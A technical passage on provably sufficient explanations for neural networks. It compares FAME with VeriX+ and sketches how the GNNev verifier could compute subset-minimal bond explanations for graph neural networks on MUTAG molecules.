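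For one traffic-sign network, FAME returned explanations averaging 322 features in 7 seconds, while VeriX+, the leading exact method, took 185 seconds and returned 338. VeriX+ guarantees that no feature can be dropped from its explanations, but this result again shows that such explanations are not always the smallest. FAME's bounds are approximate, so its explanations may contain unnecessary features, which an exact verifier can remove. On another traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a residual network for colour photographs, a type of network too complex for exact methods alone.

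FAME could be applied to a GNN when the graph is fixed and only the node features vary, because the GNN is then equivalent to an ordinary network. Applying it when the edges can vary is harder, because FAME relies on CROWN for its linear bounds, and CROWN is hard to use when the graph is unknown.

### Sufficient explanations for nonlinear GNNs

No published method appears to compute provably sufficient, subset-minimal explanations for nonlinear GNNs. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* notes that researchers have studied such explanations extensively for tabular data and images but little for graphs. Cavalcante and Rocha write that nobody had applied them directly to GNNs.

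A short program could still run the deletion procedure with GNNev, which accepts any list of edges that may change. The program would pass GNNev the edges dropped so far and the one being tested, with a budget large enough to delete them all. An average MUTAG compound has about 20 bonds, so at 300 seconds per call the procedure would take at most 100 minutes.

Many solver calls would be unnecessary. If deleting a single bond changes the prediction, that bond belongs to every sufficient explanation, and running the network once with each bond deleted finds all such bonds. Boumazouza and colleagues use the same shortcut in FAME, since adding several necessary features to an explanation at once is always safe.

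Some verifier calls would probably time out, since GNNev settled only 136 of the 188 MUTAG compounds with up to ten deletions allowed. If the procedure keeps a bond whenever its call times out, the explanation is still provably sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary bonds.

The user must also decide which altered molecules the verifier should consider. If it checks every possible deletion, a bond may appear in the explanation only because removing it produces a fragment that no chemist would test. Adding rules of chemistry as constraints excludes such fragments. Every set that was sufficient before remains sufficient, and smaller sets may become sufficient. For counterfactuals, the same rules may increase the minimum number of edits but cannot reduce it.
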